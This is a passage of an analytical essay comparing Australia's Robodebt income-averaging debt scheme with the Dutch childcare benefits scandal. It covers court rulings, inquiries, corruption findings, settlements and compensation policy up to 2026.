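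In Australia the headline figures were savings and debts raised. O'Brien and Chen report that the department paid three private debt collection firms a total of A$11.6 million in commission between 2015 and 2021, so the firms earned more when they collected more, whether or not the person owed the money. The department was a party to every tribunal case and could have counted how many it had lost at any time.

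The department may even have had an error rate. O'Brien and Chen write that pilot testing found errors in 95 per cent of averaged results, most of them overstating the debt, and that the department launched the system without fixing this. The figure probably counts errors of any size, and testers could find an error only where they had the person's actual pay, so it is weak evidence about people who never replied. It is also hard to reconcile with the department's statement to the Ombudsman, Glenn, in 2017 that it had not modelled how many debts were likely to be too high or too low. Either these were different exercises or the department gave him a wrong answer.

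### The Council of State changes course

In April 2019 the Council of State ruled on the case of a parent who could prove she had paid €11,775.56 of an €11,891 childcare bill. It held that the gap of €115.44, about 1 per cent, was too small for her to lose the whole benefit. The ruling widened an existing exception for rounding differences but kept the rule that parents who could not prove they had paid the full bill were entitled to nothing. On 23 October the court abandoned that rule in two rulings, one of them about a family that had to repay €34,566.

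The old doctrine rested on a strict reading of the Childcare Act and section 26 of the General Act on Means-Tested Benefits, under which a parent who had not paid the full cost had to repay the entire benefit. Dutch administrative law has a general principle that a decision must not harm people out of proportion to its purpose, but it applies only where a statute leaves the agency a choice. The court thought these two statutes left none, so it did not consider whether full repayment was proportionate.

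In October 2019 the court read both statutes differently. The Childcare Act makes the amount of benefit depend on the parents' means and the cost of the care, and the court now inferred that the office could set a benefit for a parent who had paid part of that cost. Section 26 required the parent to pay but did not require the office to recover everything. Because the office had a choice, the principle of proportionality applied after all.

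The judges asked the Benefits Office why it needed such a severe rule. It answered that parents would have little reason to state the cost of care correctly if overstating it led at worst to a smaller benefit. The court accepted deterrence as a legitimate aim, but did not accept that this justified taking the whole benefit from someone who had demonstrably paid part of the bill.

The court said it changed course because of the serious financial consequences it had seen in a large number of cases, and because of publications including the National Ombudsman's report. Professor Marseille accepted that section 26 is strictly worded, but objected that the court should have admitted that its earlier reading of the Childcare Act was wrong. The distinction mattered because, if the old reading was a mistake, the office had been refusing people money the law allowed them all along, whereas if the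 court had only updated its interpretation, the old decisions were correct when the office made them. The judges left it to the office to decide what to do about past cases.

Snel and his colleague at social affairs, Tamara van Ark, had already decided on 9 October, two weeks before the rulings, to introduce proportionate benefits. A decree introduced them on 25 December.

### The Amato orders

Deanna Amato challenged a Robodebt in the Federal Court of Australia. On 27 November 2019 Justice Davies made orders in her favour with the government's agreement, so there was no trial. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, explains why the debts were unlawful.

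To demand money back, the department needed evidence of what the person had earned in the fortnights for which it paid them. An annual average could not show this, because steady wages and half a year without work can produce the same average. The person's silence was not evidence either, because the department had to prove the debt. Without probative evidence, the decision was legally "irrational", meaning that no logical reasoning from the evidence could support it.

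The two courts found different faults. In the Dutch cases, everyone could agree on the facts, such as a parent being €200 short, and the dispute was over the consequences. The Dutch ruling gave officials more room to weigh a family's circumstances. In Amato's case, the department had never established the facts, and the Australian orders required officials to find out what someone had earned before demanding anything.

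### One appeal at a time

Carney counts 794,000 unfounded debts. The tribunal's 545 decisions on averaging cover about seven in every 10,000 of them, and members rejected averaging in 431 of those decisions. At the scheme's average of about A$4,070 per person, giving up all 431 cases would have cost the government some A$1.75 million, a thousandth of what it was claiming. An agency in that position can lose every appeal at little cost, as long as each loss affects only the person who appealed.

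Whether a ruling should affect only one case depends on why the agency lost. A reviewer's finding that Ms H had left her job in November concerned only Ms H, but a tribunal member's finding that an average cannot prove what anybody earned in a given fortnight applied to every debt raised in the same way. The department needed no further appeals to know this. The Royal Commission found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality became apparent at the beginning of 2017. According to the government's response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the later phase of the scheme consisted of 681,292 reviews, and most of the people the scheme targeted were targeted after that point.

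Counting successful appeals would not have exposed the Dutch rule, because the judges applied it too. But Dutch officials were also reluctant to extend a correction for one group to others. By August 2019 Snel had halted debt collection from the CAF 11 parents, and he had to decide whether to do the same for the 8,405 parents in the other cases, 4,527 of whom still had tax or benefit debts. His officials advised against it, partly because people might take a halt as an admission that those cases had gone wrong too. He followed the advice, and collection continued until parliament forced him to stop it in November.

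## Responsibility and compensation in Australia, 2020–2026

The Amato orders concerned one woman's debt, but in June 2021 Justice Murphy of the Federal Court had to consider the whole scheme, because Katherine Prygodicz and five others had asked him to approve the settlement of their class action against the government. Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, called Robodebt "a massive failure of public administration". He wrote that it should have been obvious to the responsible ministers and senior officials that many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work, and that averaging could therefore show an overpayment where there was none. By the end of May 2017 the government had also lost about 29 tribunal cases over averaging.

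### Blunder or knowing illegality

The class action also alleged that the government knew it was acting unlawfully, which could have brought extra damages. Murphy saw little evidence of that and cited the saying that one should usually choose a stuff-up over a conspiracy. It is much easier to prove that ministers and officials should have known averaging was unreliable than to prove that they knew the scheme was unlawful.

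Murphy had only the papers to judge from, because the case settled before trial and nobody had cross-examined the officials. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judgment that replaced the 2021 settlement with a larger one, Beach (2026) says the applicants' lawyers also lacked many of the documents that the Royal Commission later made public. Later inquiries found that a few officials deceived other officials while many more failed to ask questions or speak up, and Murphy's choice between blunder and conspiracy leaves out much of this.

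### Refunds and the first settlement

In 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. By the time the parties settled, it had refunded A$707.9 million of the A$751 million it had collected and had promised to refund the rest. The remaining dispute was mainly over interest, to compensate people for the time the government had held their money. Murphy thought the claim for interest was strong. He thought the negligence claim was weak because he doubted that the government owed benefit recipients a legal duty of care when it raised debts.

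The government agreed to pay A$112 million, including legal costs. About 394,000 people qualified for a share, which depended on how much the government had taken from them and how long it had kept the money. The court approved A$8.4 million for legal costs, which left an average of about A$260 per person.

About 254,000 of the 648,000 class action members received no money from the settlement. Around 52,000 of them had faced an averaged debt but never paid any of it. Most of the other 202,000 had sent in payslips or bank statements after a Robodebt letter, and the department had calculated their debts from those. Murphy thought their claims would probably fail because the income figures were accurate. The result is legally sound but odd, because if Centrelink had really overpaid two people by A$2,000 each, the one who ignored the letters got a refund with interest, while the one who sent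 in payslips had to pay.

### What the Royal Commission found

The Labor government elected in 2022 set up the Royal Commission that August under Catherine Holmes, a former judge. Her July 2023 report blamed people at every level for quite different failings.

Holmes faulted Scott Morrison for not questioning the proposal he took to Cabinet. In February 2015 he had signed a minute saying that the plan would need new legislation, but within weeks the proposal said it would not. Holmes found that he knew the plan still involved averaging, that nothing had changed, and that he "chose not to inquire" why the warning had disappeared. Cabinet's handbook made ministers responsible for the accuracy of what they brought to it. On Holmes's account, if he had asked Serena Wilson, the Social Services deputy secretary, she would have told him that Human Services had apparently given up averaging. That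 answer was wrong, but it would have contradicted what Morrison understood, so asking her might have exposed the false statement in the proposal.

Holmes also thought Morrison had shaped the proposal before he saw it. In interviews in January 2015, Morrison called himself a "welfare cop on the beat" and spoke of people cheating the system together with people who had made mistakes. Malisa Golightly, the Human Services deputy secretary, sent a link to one of these interviews to Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department. Campbell later agreed that the language had mattered to both of them because it showed the direction he wanted. Holmes described a sense of pressure that passed down through the management of both departments. She did not find that Morrison had ordered an unlawful scheme.

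Other people knew about the problem and did not tell those who needed to know, though Holmes did not blame them for every omission. When Wilson and the head of Social Services met Morrison on 21 and 22 January 2015, they did not mention their department's objections. Holmes thought this "not unreasonable", since the plan was still at an early stage and Human Services had not yet replied. By March, Cabinet was about to decide, and silence was much harder to excuse. The Royal Commission found that Campbell fell short of her obligations, according to the Goulburn Post.

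The part lawyers played is clearest from the remedies that the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme proposed. It recommended regular training for departmental lawyers on protecting their professional independence, a place for the Australian Government Solicitor on the panel that selects each department's chief counsel, and an agreement obliging the two departments to share legal advice where their work overlaps. It also recommended teaching lawyers who advise on tribunal decisions that they must give due regard to those decisions. The Social Services lawyers had been right in 2014, and the harder problem was what happened to correct advice when a programme manager did not want it.

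The Royal Commission treated active deception separately from these failures. The proposal to Cabinet contained a false assurance, and in 2017 Social Services deceived the Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose report the government then used to defend the scheme. Commissioner Holmes therefore recommended that department heads and their staff have a legal duty to use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman, that departmental lawyers oversee their department's answers, and that the Ombudsman keep a log of all communications.

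Holmes criticised Alan Tudge, the human services minister from February 2016, for responding to attacks on the scheme by using information about individual benefit recipients in the media to distract from its problems and discourage comment. She called this an abuse of ministerial power, made worse because many of the people affected depended on his department for their living. It also made complaints a less reliable way to detect errors, since people who see a minister discuss other complainants' files in the press have good reason not to complain.

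Morrison "rejected completely" the finding that he had misled Cabinet (The New Daily, *Scott Morrison rejects findings he misled government during Robodebt inception*, 2023). Tudge said his lawyers could find no basis for a successful civil or criminal case against him (RealKM, *Robodebt royal commission findings revealed, individuals referred for criminal prosecution*). Stuart Robert, the minister responsible when the scheme ended, welcomed the report and said he had worked hard to get the legal advice and close the scheme down.

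Holmes put her referrals of individuals in a sealed chapter so that publicity would not prejudice later proceedings. The public did not officially learn whom she had named until March 2026. She had referred matters to the federal police, the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the Australian Public Service Commission, a legal professional body and department heads, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026).

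### The public service conduct inquiry

The Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the conduct of federal officials, received 16 of these cases, according to the Australian Computer Society. In September 2024 the commission announced that 12 of the 16 people had breached the public service code of conduct, 97 times in total. It named only the two former heads of Human Services. Campbell had breached the code 12 times and her successor, Renée Leon, 13 times.

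The code requires care and diligence as well as honesty, so an official can breach it by failing to seek legal advice or by acting too slowly on a known doubt. It is therefore the test closest to the ordinary failings behind Robodebt. The result in Leon's case was uncomfortable, because she was the department head who had raised the question of lawfulness with the chief counsel in 2018. She replied that she had obtained definitive legal advice as quickly as she could and acted on it when it arrived.

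The available penalties range from a reprimand, through fines and demotion, to dismissal, and all of them can be imposed only on someone who still works for the public service. Campbell and Leon had both left. Holmes had anticipated this problem and recommended amending the Public Service Act to make clear that the Public Service Commissioner can investigate former department heads, and to allow a formal disciplinary declaration against people who have left. A declaration would record the finding but would not take away a salary or a pension.

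### From refusal to investigation

The National Anti-Corruption Commission began work in July 2023, the month it received Holmes's six referrals. On 6 June 2024 it announced that it would not investigate them. According to The New Daily (2024), it said the Royal Commission had already fully explored the six people's conduct, so an investigation was unlikely to obtain significant new evidence and "would not add value in the public interest".

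Hundreds of members of the public complained about the decision. Gail Furness, the independent inspector who oversees the anti-corruption body, examined it and criticised the role of the body's head, Paul Brereton. He had declared a conflict of interest because he knew one of the six well, but had not then acted on it properly. Region (2024) reported that Furness classed this as "officer misconduct", which in this case meant conduct that was not unlawful but arose from a mistake of law or fact. In December 2024 Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, took over the decision. He concluded that all six referrals raised a corruption issue and that an investigation was in the public interest.

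The investigation, Operation Myrtleford, started on 4 April 2025 under a deputy commissioner, Kylie Kilgour, and Brereton took no part. Her team heard more than 40 witnesses, all in private, and published its report on 11 March 2026. By then the original reason for refusing to investigate had turned out to be wrong. Mark Withnell, the Human Services manager in charge of the 2015 proposal, gave the investigators evidence that the Royal Commission had not had. He told them that he had crafted the changes that made it look as though averaging had been removed from the proposal.

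### The legal test and the evidence

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) assessed whether each person's conduct met the definition of corruption in the Act that created the Commission. The relevant parts of that definition cover officials who perform public duties dishonestly, or who breach public trust by performing them for an improper purpose. The wrongdoing must be deliberate in some way, so the definition excludes careless or even disastrous work done in good faith.

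Kilgour found that Withnell had met it by telling two Social Services managers in February 2015 that the new system would not involve averaging, when he knew it would. She reasoned in part that he could not have believed both in the savings and in this assurance. Human Services planned 867,000 interventions over three years, or about 289,000 a year, and Withnell knew that it had the staff for fewer than 30,000 manual investigations a year. If officers had averaged income only after a proper investigation, the plan would have been "physically and economically untenable", in the words of the report as quoted by ACS.

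She did not find that he had meant to mislead Cabinet. She thought two colleagues might have persuaded him by late February that the plan needed no new legislation. He may therefore have lied about the method while believing it was legal. She wrote that the circumstances might lessen his moral culpability, but still classed the conduct as serious corruption.

The finding against Wilson concerns two replies to the Ombudsman in 2017. The Ombudsman's office had asked Social Services for its legal advice, and Wilson left the 2014 advice out of the first reply, dated 23 February. The second, dated 1 March, gave the impression that Human Services had changed how it would use averaging, that Social Services had therefore dropped its view that the law needed to change, and that the 2014 advice had concerned a different proposal. Kilgour found that Wilson knew each of these statements was misleading.

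The finding is damaging, despite its technical subject, because the Ombudsman's investigation could have exposed the legal problem while the scheme was still fairly new.

Kilgour did not refer either of them to prosecutors. The possible offences were giving false or misleading information to an official and trying dishonestly to influence one, and a criminal court would have needed proof beyond reasonable doubt. The agency can compel people to answer questions, even when the answers incriminate them, but prosecutors cannot use those answers against them. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains this limit as necessary for getting at the truth. Both cases depended on such answers. Kilgour thought a jury would have to consider innocent explanations without Withnell's admission that he crafted the changes and Wilson's that she had probably left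 out the advice.

Kilgour's report called it a common misunderstanding that Holmes had referred anyone to the agency for prosecution, since the agency does not prosecute. Michael West Media's *The 'Robodebt Six' and the NACC deception* (2026) accused Kilgour of misrepresenting Holmes. Kilgour is right about the agency's function, but many people had heard in 2023 that the Royal Commission wanted prosecutions, and none followed. Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse, told the news agency AAP that the outcome was "grossly disappointing but not surprising". In 2017 Centrelink had taken A$11,500 from her bank account overnight, although she had agreed to a payment plan.

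### Two verdicts on Morrison

Kilgour cleared Morrison, Campbell and two other senior officials, Catherine Halbert and Annette Musolino. She found that Morrison had been honest, and did not accept that he should have realised the proposal was misleading, because ministers are entitled to rely on their departments. She blamed his failure to notice on the two departments, especially Social Services. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) took this as vindication. He repeated his view that history would have been very different if Social Services had not withheld its advice. He also pointed out that officials had conceived the scheme, that it began operating after he had left the portfolio, and that the proposal had included a pilot to find problems first.

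The first two points are fair up to a point, though the manual phase was running by July 2015, before he left the portfolio that September. The pilot is a weaker defence because it was not designed to show whether the debts were right.

Holmes and Kilgour disagree partly because they had different tasks. Holmes asked whether Morrison had met a minister's responsibility to Cabinet, and Kilgour asked whether he had been corrupt. But they do contradict each other on whether he should have noticed the problem. Kilgour had better evidence about the old practice of averaging as a last resort, which makes it easier to see how a minister could read "no change" in the proposal and believe it. That evidence does not explain why a plan that had needed legislation in February no longer needed it in March, and on that point Holmes's criticism seems to me to still hold.

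### Deception of officials and the rule itself

The corruption findings were that Withnell misled another department and Wilson misled an oversight body. Nobody has faced a corruption finding for deciding to treat an annual total as proof of fortnightly earnings, for moving the burden of proof onto people who had left the benefit system years before, or for continuing the scheme after the tribunal had begun to reject the debts.

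This follows from the legal test for corruption, which requires dishonesty or an improper purpose. Recovering overpayments is a proper purpose, and someone who sets a harmful rule in the honest belief that it is lawful is not corrupt. Treating every bad policy as corruption would be unworkable, and would probably make officials even more reluctant to write things down. But under this test, the most serious sanction in the system applied to concealing the rule's defects and not to choosing the rule.

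The case also fits the tracing condition badly. On Kilgour's account, Withnell understood how the system would work but had no authority to approve it, while Morrison and his Cabinet colleagues had the authority but did not understand what they were approving. Monash Lens complains that ministers can escape responsibility simply by saying "I was not advised". It goes too far in saying that Morrison orchestrated the whole scheme, which Human Services had already put to Social Services before he became the minister. But the complaint is a good one, because if ignorance fully excuses a minister, officials who keep the minister ignorant also protect the minister from blame.

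Kilgour made no recommendations, because the government had already carried out the Royal Commission's proposals on budget papers and on dealing with the Ombudsman. Among the causes, she described a "profound ignorance of social security law" at Human Services, a rushed timetable, and a failure to involve the department's own lawyers in developing the system. She thought it very likely that, with competent independent legal advice before the proposal went forward, the government would have approved the scheme only with new legislation, if at all.

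### The second settlement

In September 2024 two members of the class action, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, sought to appeal against the 2021 settlement, arguing that no judge would have approved A$112 million if the Royal Commission's documents had been available. The two sides reached agreement through mediation in July 2025 and signed a new settlement that September. On 23 June 2026 Justice Beach set aside the old orders, with both sides' consent, and approved the new terms.

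The new settlement rests on an additional claim, misfeasance in public office. A claimant has to show that an official did something invalid while purporting to carry out public duties, that it caused damage, and that the official knew of, or was recklessly indifferent to, both its unlawfulness and the likely harm. Because recklessness is enough, this claim addresses the decision to keep running a harmful rule more directly than the corruption findings do. The claim named the holders of five senior posts, including the head and the chief counsel of Human Services.

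Beach did not decide whether any of the officials was liable, and he said the elements of the claim are not easy to prove. He thought the government would have been liable for its officials' conduct if they were liable, and that the case was stronger for the period from 2017, when the problems were widely known. The government agreed to pay six months before Kilgour cleared Campbell and Musolino of corruption. The two outcomes are compatible, because a settlement is a judgement about risk and the tests for liability and corruption differ, but the public is left paying a very large sum for misconduct that no court has found.

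The government will pay up to A$548.5 million, on top of the earlier A$112 million. The new amount includes A$475 million for compensation, up to A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million for legal costs. Omni Bridgeway, which helped fund the appeal, receives A$35 million of the compensation money.

| Group | Fixed payment |
|---|---|
| Paid all or part of a debt based wholly on averaging | A$1,750 |
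| Paid more than the department's later recalculation showed they owed | A$1,750 |
| Had an averaged debt but paid nothing | A$1,000, if they show loss |
| Paid no more than the recalculation showed they owed | A$1,000, if they show loss |
| Debt calculated only from income details they supplied after a Robodebt letter | None |

People in the first four groups can instead choose an individual assessment, which requires evidence but can pay much more, including up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness and aggravated damages with no upper limit. For the first time, the settlement also covers people who developed such an illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt had materially contributed to the death. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that Beach thanked people including Jenny Miller and Kath Madgwick, whose sons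 Rhys Cauzzo and Jarrad Madgwick died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

In 2021 people did not have to register to receive their share. This time they did, and about 125,000 had done so by the deadline in May 2026. That is at most 29 per cent of the 433,000 people with averaged debts. One objector told the court that vulnerable people were unlikely to understand the need to register. The scheme's history supports this, since only 40 per cent of people responded to the department's letters in the 2015 pilots. Compensation again depended on answering a notice, this time sent by post, email, text message or online inbox. Registering was easier than meeting the old demand for payslips, because the fixed payments require very little evidence, but people who had moved or no longer opened letters from Centrelink could miss out as before.

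According to Services Australia, the law firm Gordon Legal, which ran the class action and now administers the settlement, expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028. Recipients will not pay tax on the money, and those on benefits will not have to report it as income. They must still report changes in their savings, so a large payment left in the bank could affect a benefit that depends on assets.

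### What the scheme cost

Press reports put the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, and Carney gives a similar total. The figure adds the two settlements to the A$1.751 billion in debts that the government cancelled or refunded. It is a reasonable measure of the scale of the wrong, but it overstates what the government lost, because about A$1 billion of those debts had never been paid and the refunds returned money that the government should not have had.

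The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme calculated that Robodebt had saved about A$406 million and cost about A$971 million, including the costs of running the scheme, trying to repair it, cancelling the debts and settling the first class action. This was a net loss of about A$565 million on a package that the 2015 budget had expected to save A$1.7 billion. The second settlement would bring the loss to about A$1.1 billion if the government pays the full amount. It may pay somewhat less, because any compensation money left over when the settlement scheme ends goes back to the government.

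## Responsibility and compensation in the Netherlands, 2019–2026

The Dutch parliament investigated the childcare scandal itself, whereas the Australian government asked a former judge to determine who was to blame for Robodebt, and agencies then examined the people she had referred to them, mostly in private. On 2 July 2020 the House of Representatives set up a committee of eight of its members to find out what ministers had known about the hard approach, how far they had steered it and why it had lasted so long. The committee questioned ministers, senior officials and other insiders in public and under oath from 16 to 26 November, and published *Unprecedented injustice* on 17 December.

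In November 2019 an advisory committee under Piet Hein Donner, a former minister who had headed the Council of State until 2018, concluded that the Benefits Office had treated the CAF 11 parents with "institutional bias", meaning that it had approached the whole group as probable fraudsters. Menno Snel, the state secretary, resigned that December under pressure from parliament. According to the Dutch House of Representatives, 280 of the 287 CAF 11 parents had received compensation by Christmas Eve. The government later made institutional bias a ground for compensating tens of thousands of other parents.

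### The 2020 inquiry

The committee had less than six months to examine the role of ministers and the most senior officials from 2013 to November 2019. Its remit excluded lower-ranking staff, the blacklist, the use of nationality in risk profiles and any compensation after November 2019. It also excluded the conduct of the House, except where the House had played a prominent part.

The committee nevertheless blamed all three branches of the state. Cabinet and parliament had passed a highly inflexible law and given far too little thought to proportionality. The Ministry of Finance had run the benefit as a mass process, and the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment had fallen far short in its responsibility for the policy. The administrative courts had for years helped to keep up a ruthless application of the law that went beyond what it prescribed. As a result, the committee wrote, "parents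 never had a chance".

It found that the ministers Frans Weekers, Eric Wiebes, Lodewijk Asscher and Mark Rutte had all helped to start the hard line on fraud, but had known different things. Weekers had seen signs that the repayments were disproportionate, but did not know that the office stopped the benefits of whole groups or how it decided that a parent had acted with intent. Senior officials testified that the all-or-nothing rule had made them uneasy, but little of that unease had reached ministers in writing. Weekers and Wiebes spoke of a "layer of loam" in the tax administration that information could not get through.

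The committee accepted none of the usual explanations as an excuse, including the courts' approval and the division of responsibility between two ministries. It listed ten moments at which ministers or senior officials could have decided differently, from the omission of a hardship clause to the summer of 2019, when Snel waited for Donner's advice before compensating anyone. The date and the decision-maker can be identified for most of these, but only the date is known for the most damaging one, the choice of the strict reading in 2009. The tracing condition is therefore not met for the decision at the root of the scandal, since nobody can say who chose the rule or whether that person understood what it would do.

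The committee also complained that the House had repeatedly received late, incomplete or wrong answers, some of which officials had shaped to secure a legal or political result. The cabinet had withheld internal advice on the ground that it contained officials' personal policy views, a practice known as the Rutte doctrine. The committee thought the government regularly applied that ground too broadly.

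### The cabinet resigns

Rutte's third cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, a few days before parliament was due to debate the report. Dutch ministers answer to parliament for what their officials do, whether or not they knew of it, and the four governing parties accepted that responsibility jointly by resigning. Rutte said people at every level of the political, administrative and legal system had made mistakes. Asscher had stepped down as Labour Party leader the day before the cabinet resigned. Wiebes, by then minister of economic affairs, left office at once, while most of his colleagues stayed on as caretakers during the pandemic.

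The resignation had few political consequences for the government. An election was already due in March 2021, Rutte's party won it, and in January 2022 he formed a new cabinet with the same four parties.

Parliament had earlier punished late payment of benefits more readily than full reclaims. Weekers resigned in early 2014 after a long debate about a rule that each applicant must use a single bank account, which had delayed many people's benefits. The delays affected a great many voters and were easy to see. Full reclaims were ruining far fewer families at the time, and most politicians took those families for fraudsters. No minister's position was in danger because of the reclaims.

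### Why it happened

The House set up a second committee in February 2022 to explain how the scandal had been possible and to examine fraud policy across social security. It held 40 public hearings in September and October 2023. Only three of its eight members remained in parliament after an early election that November, and they presented *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law") on 26 February 2024.

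The main conclusion of a later inquiry by a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives was that all three branches of the state had been blind to how inhumanely they treated citizens. The committee traced this to a series of choices. The legislature had made recipients responsible for getting complicated information right, classed their mistakes as fraud and raised the fines. Governments had cut the agencies' budgets on the assumption that this would do no harm. The administrative courts had known how devastating the results were and had ignored them. The finding that MPs and journalists had driven the harsh approach with one-sided stories about fraud filled the largest gap in the first inquiry. The committee believed the same patterns were still in place and warned that such treatment could happen again tomorrow.

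This division of blame fits what happened. The Benefits Office relied on the courts, the courts relied on the statute, and the MPs who had passed the statute wanted results against fraud. Ministers relied on what officials told them. Each could honestly blame somebody else. But when responsibility is spread so widely, little is required of any one person. The committee's recommendations are for institutions and include no sanctions for individuals. It wanted laws tested against the constitution, a right to personal contact with the government, better-paid legal aid lawyers and, eventually, the abolition of the benefits system.

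Individual ministers therefore faced political consequences, while officials faced hardly any public ones. No Dutch body published disciplinary findings against named officials, whereas the Australian Public Service Commission published findings against two department heads.

### Judges, fines and prosecutors

In November 2021 the Council of State's judicial division published a study of its own childcare rulings and concluded that it had held to the strict line for too long. Its chairman, Bart Jan van Ettekoven, apologised to the parents. The district courts had published a similar reflection the month before, admitting that they had kept following the Council of State when they might have resisted. These admissions went further than the October 2019 ruling, in which the Council changed its reading of the law without saying that the old one was wrong.

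The 2024 committee wanted to move the division out of the Council of State, which also advises on bills, and into the ordinary judiciary. This case is weak evidence for the move, though there may be good reasons for it. The Council's advisers had recommended a hardship clause in 2004, so its judges were certainly not protecting the Council's own advice when they later saw no room for leniency.

The data protection authority, whose investigation had exposed the use of nationality, fined the Ministry of Finance €2.75 million in December 2021 for processing applicants' nationality in an unlawful and discriminatory way. In April 2022 it added a fine of €3.7 million for the FSV blacklist, its highest up to then. The two fines totalled €6.45 million, equal to 215 of the flat payments that parents received. Such fines go to the treasury, so the money stayed within the state.

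In May 2020 the Ministry of Finance reported the tax administration to the Public Prosecution Service on suspicion that officials had demanded money they knew people did not owe and had discriminated in the course of their work. On 7 January 2021, a week before the cabinet fell, the service announced that it would not open a criminal investigation. It found insufficient grounds to suspect officials of either offence. The tax administration, as part of the state, is immune from prosecution, and the service thought that politicians should judge failures of policy and administration.

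The first offence requires knowledge, and the rulings that had left parents without a remedy gave officials a defence. An official who reclaimed €9,000 over a €200 shortfall in 2014 could cite the country's highest administrative court. Even in 2009, before any such ruling, the State Advocate had called the strict reading arguable. Australian officials had no comparable defence after 2017, when the tribunal was repeatedly rejecting the debts they raised. Many parents found the decision not to prosecute hard to accept, but a prosecutor would have struggled to show that any one official knew the money was not owed.

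### A flat payment on light checks

On 22 December 2020, five days after the first report, ministers decided to pay every recognised victim €30,000. The payment became known as the Catshuis scheme, after the prime minister's official residence. Staff gave each application a light check at first and fully assessed every benefit year later. Parents whose losses exceeded what they had received could then claim further damages.

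Ministers again directed decisions by policy, setting one amount and one test that a new recovery organisation within the Ministry of Finance applied to everybody who came forward. The flat sum simplified the work, since staff only had to decide whether a parent was a victim, but it did not reflect how much each family had lost. A family that had repaid €9,000 once received more than three times its loss, while a family that had repaid €9,000 in each of eight years received less than half, not counting a lost home or a broken marriage.

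The government had expected several thousand victims, according to NL Times, but recognised about 44,000. The light check missed a third of these parents, who gained recognition only in the full assessment. Whether all of them were victims depends on the test used in that assessment, and that test is now in dispute.

### The rule about letters

The dispute concerns parents whose benefit the office stopped or reclaimed because they had not answered its requests for evidence. If the office had never sent a request, the parents had no chance to defend themselves, and the government counted that as institutional bias. If it had sent a request and a reminder and they had not replied, it may have treated them correctly. Years later, it was hard to find out whether a letter had been sent.

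Eerenberg (2026), a state secretary for finance answering MPs' questions, explained that the government modelled the policy on the CAF cases, in which staff had handled files by hand and nobody had kept a central record of letters. Officials widely assumed that the records were just as incomplete for the mass process, in which computers had produced and sent many of the letters. The government therefore decided in 2020 that parents who said they had not received a letter would count as victims. Eerenberg called this a political choice with broad support in the House.

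The assumption was wrong for at least part of the mass process. A record of requests, reminders and replies did exist. Government auditors examined it and found no reason to doubt its accuracy, according to NL Times. Parliament received their results on 6 February 2026.

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC estimated that at least 20,000 compensated parents had not been victims. These parents' claims had rested on a missing letter. NRC's sources said that officials had warned about the letters from the beginning, and that successive state secretaries had known of the record but blocked its use for fear of accusations that the government was mistreating the same people twice. The ministry maintains that only a reassessment of every file could settle the number. However, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026),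 the government has no plans to reclaim any money or to find out how much it paid wrongly. The parents concerned can still claim further damages.

Eerenberg's account of the warnings is similar but milder. Before 2024, staff had pointed out that the policy was very generous and that it was implausible for so many letters to have gone missing. Managers judged each warning by the existing policy, under which a missing letter made the parent a victim, and each time they confirmed the policy or adjusted it slightly. The Benefits Office had once handled objections to the all-or-nothing rule in the same circular way. When a concrete report about the record arrived in the summer of 2024, the ministry asked the auditors to investigate, and payments continued during the year and a half the investigation took.

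### What the letters can prove

The figure of 20,000 is an estimate by insiders. About 34,000 parents gained recognition for institutional bias in at least one year, but Eerenberg could not say how many of them gained it because of a missing letter. A parent whose record contains a letter may still be a victim on another ground, if they answered it and then lost the whole year's benefit over one missing signature. A parent with no reply on record may have sent one that the office did not register.

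The court cases lend some support to NRC's finding but do not confirm its figure. Between February and the end of June 2026 the state used the record in eight civil cases. In all eight, it had compensated a parent for unanswered letters that it could now show it had sent. Those parents had gone to court for more money, so they are not a fair sample. In one case, three children had sued the state over their mother's treatment. On 24 June the Midden-Nederland district court found that the state had not acted unlawfully, because the parents had received the requests and nobody had replied. By then the family had received €718,250, including €430,250 for the mother under a March 2025 settlement. The judges did not rule on whether that compensation was justified, which is a question for the administrative courts.

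Eerenberg refuses to reassess everyone because he considers it unworkable and fears it would cause great unrest among parents. These are good reasons not to reopen 44,000 files, but reassessing a random sample of a few hundred would cause little unrest if the government promised in advance that nobody would lose money.

### Choosing which error to make

The two Dutch rules dealt with the same kind of gap in a file and resolved it in opposite directions.

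| | Reclaiming benefit, until 2019 | Compensating parents, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a missing paper | Counted against the parent | Counted against the state |
| Typical error | A family repays a year's benefit it was largely entitled to | A family with no valid claim receives €30,000 or more |
| Who bears the cost | That family | All taxpayers, and victims who wait longer |
| Could the state undo it? | Only in part | Yes, but it has promised not to |

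There is a strong case for preferring the second error, wrongly paying compensation. A wrongful reclaim falls on one household, often a poor one, and can lead to the loss of its home. If the government wrongly paid 20,000 parents €30,000 each, the total would be €600 million, or about €33 per inhabitant. The state had also written the letters and kept the files, so it was reasonable for the state to give parents the benefit of the doubt when it believed its own records were incomplete. Sandra Palmen, the state secretary for the recovery operation, gave further reasons for leaving completed assessments in place. She wanted to avoid more delay and did not want the government to falsely label parents again. Her view carries some weight because in a 2017 memo she had urged the Benefits Office to compensate the CAF 11 families.

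The policy could be justified even if NRC's figure is correct. Suppose the government rightly paid 24,000 parents and wrongly paid 20,000. Paying all of them was better than paying none as long as wrongly refusing a victim does at least 83 per cent as much harm as wrongly paying somebody else (20,000 divided by 24,000). Most people would put that percentage much higher.

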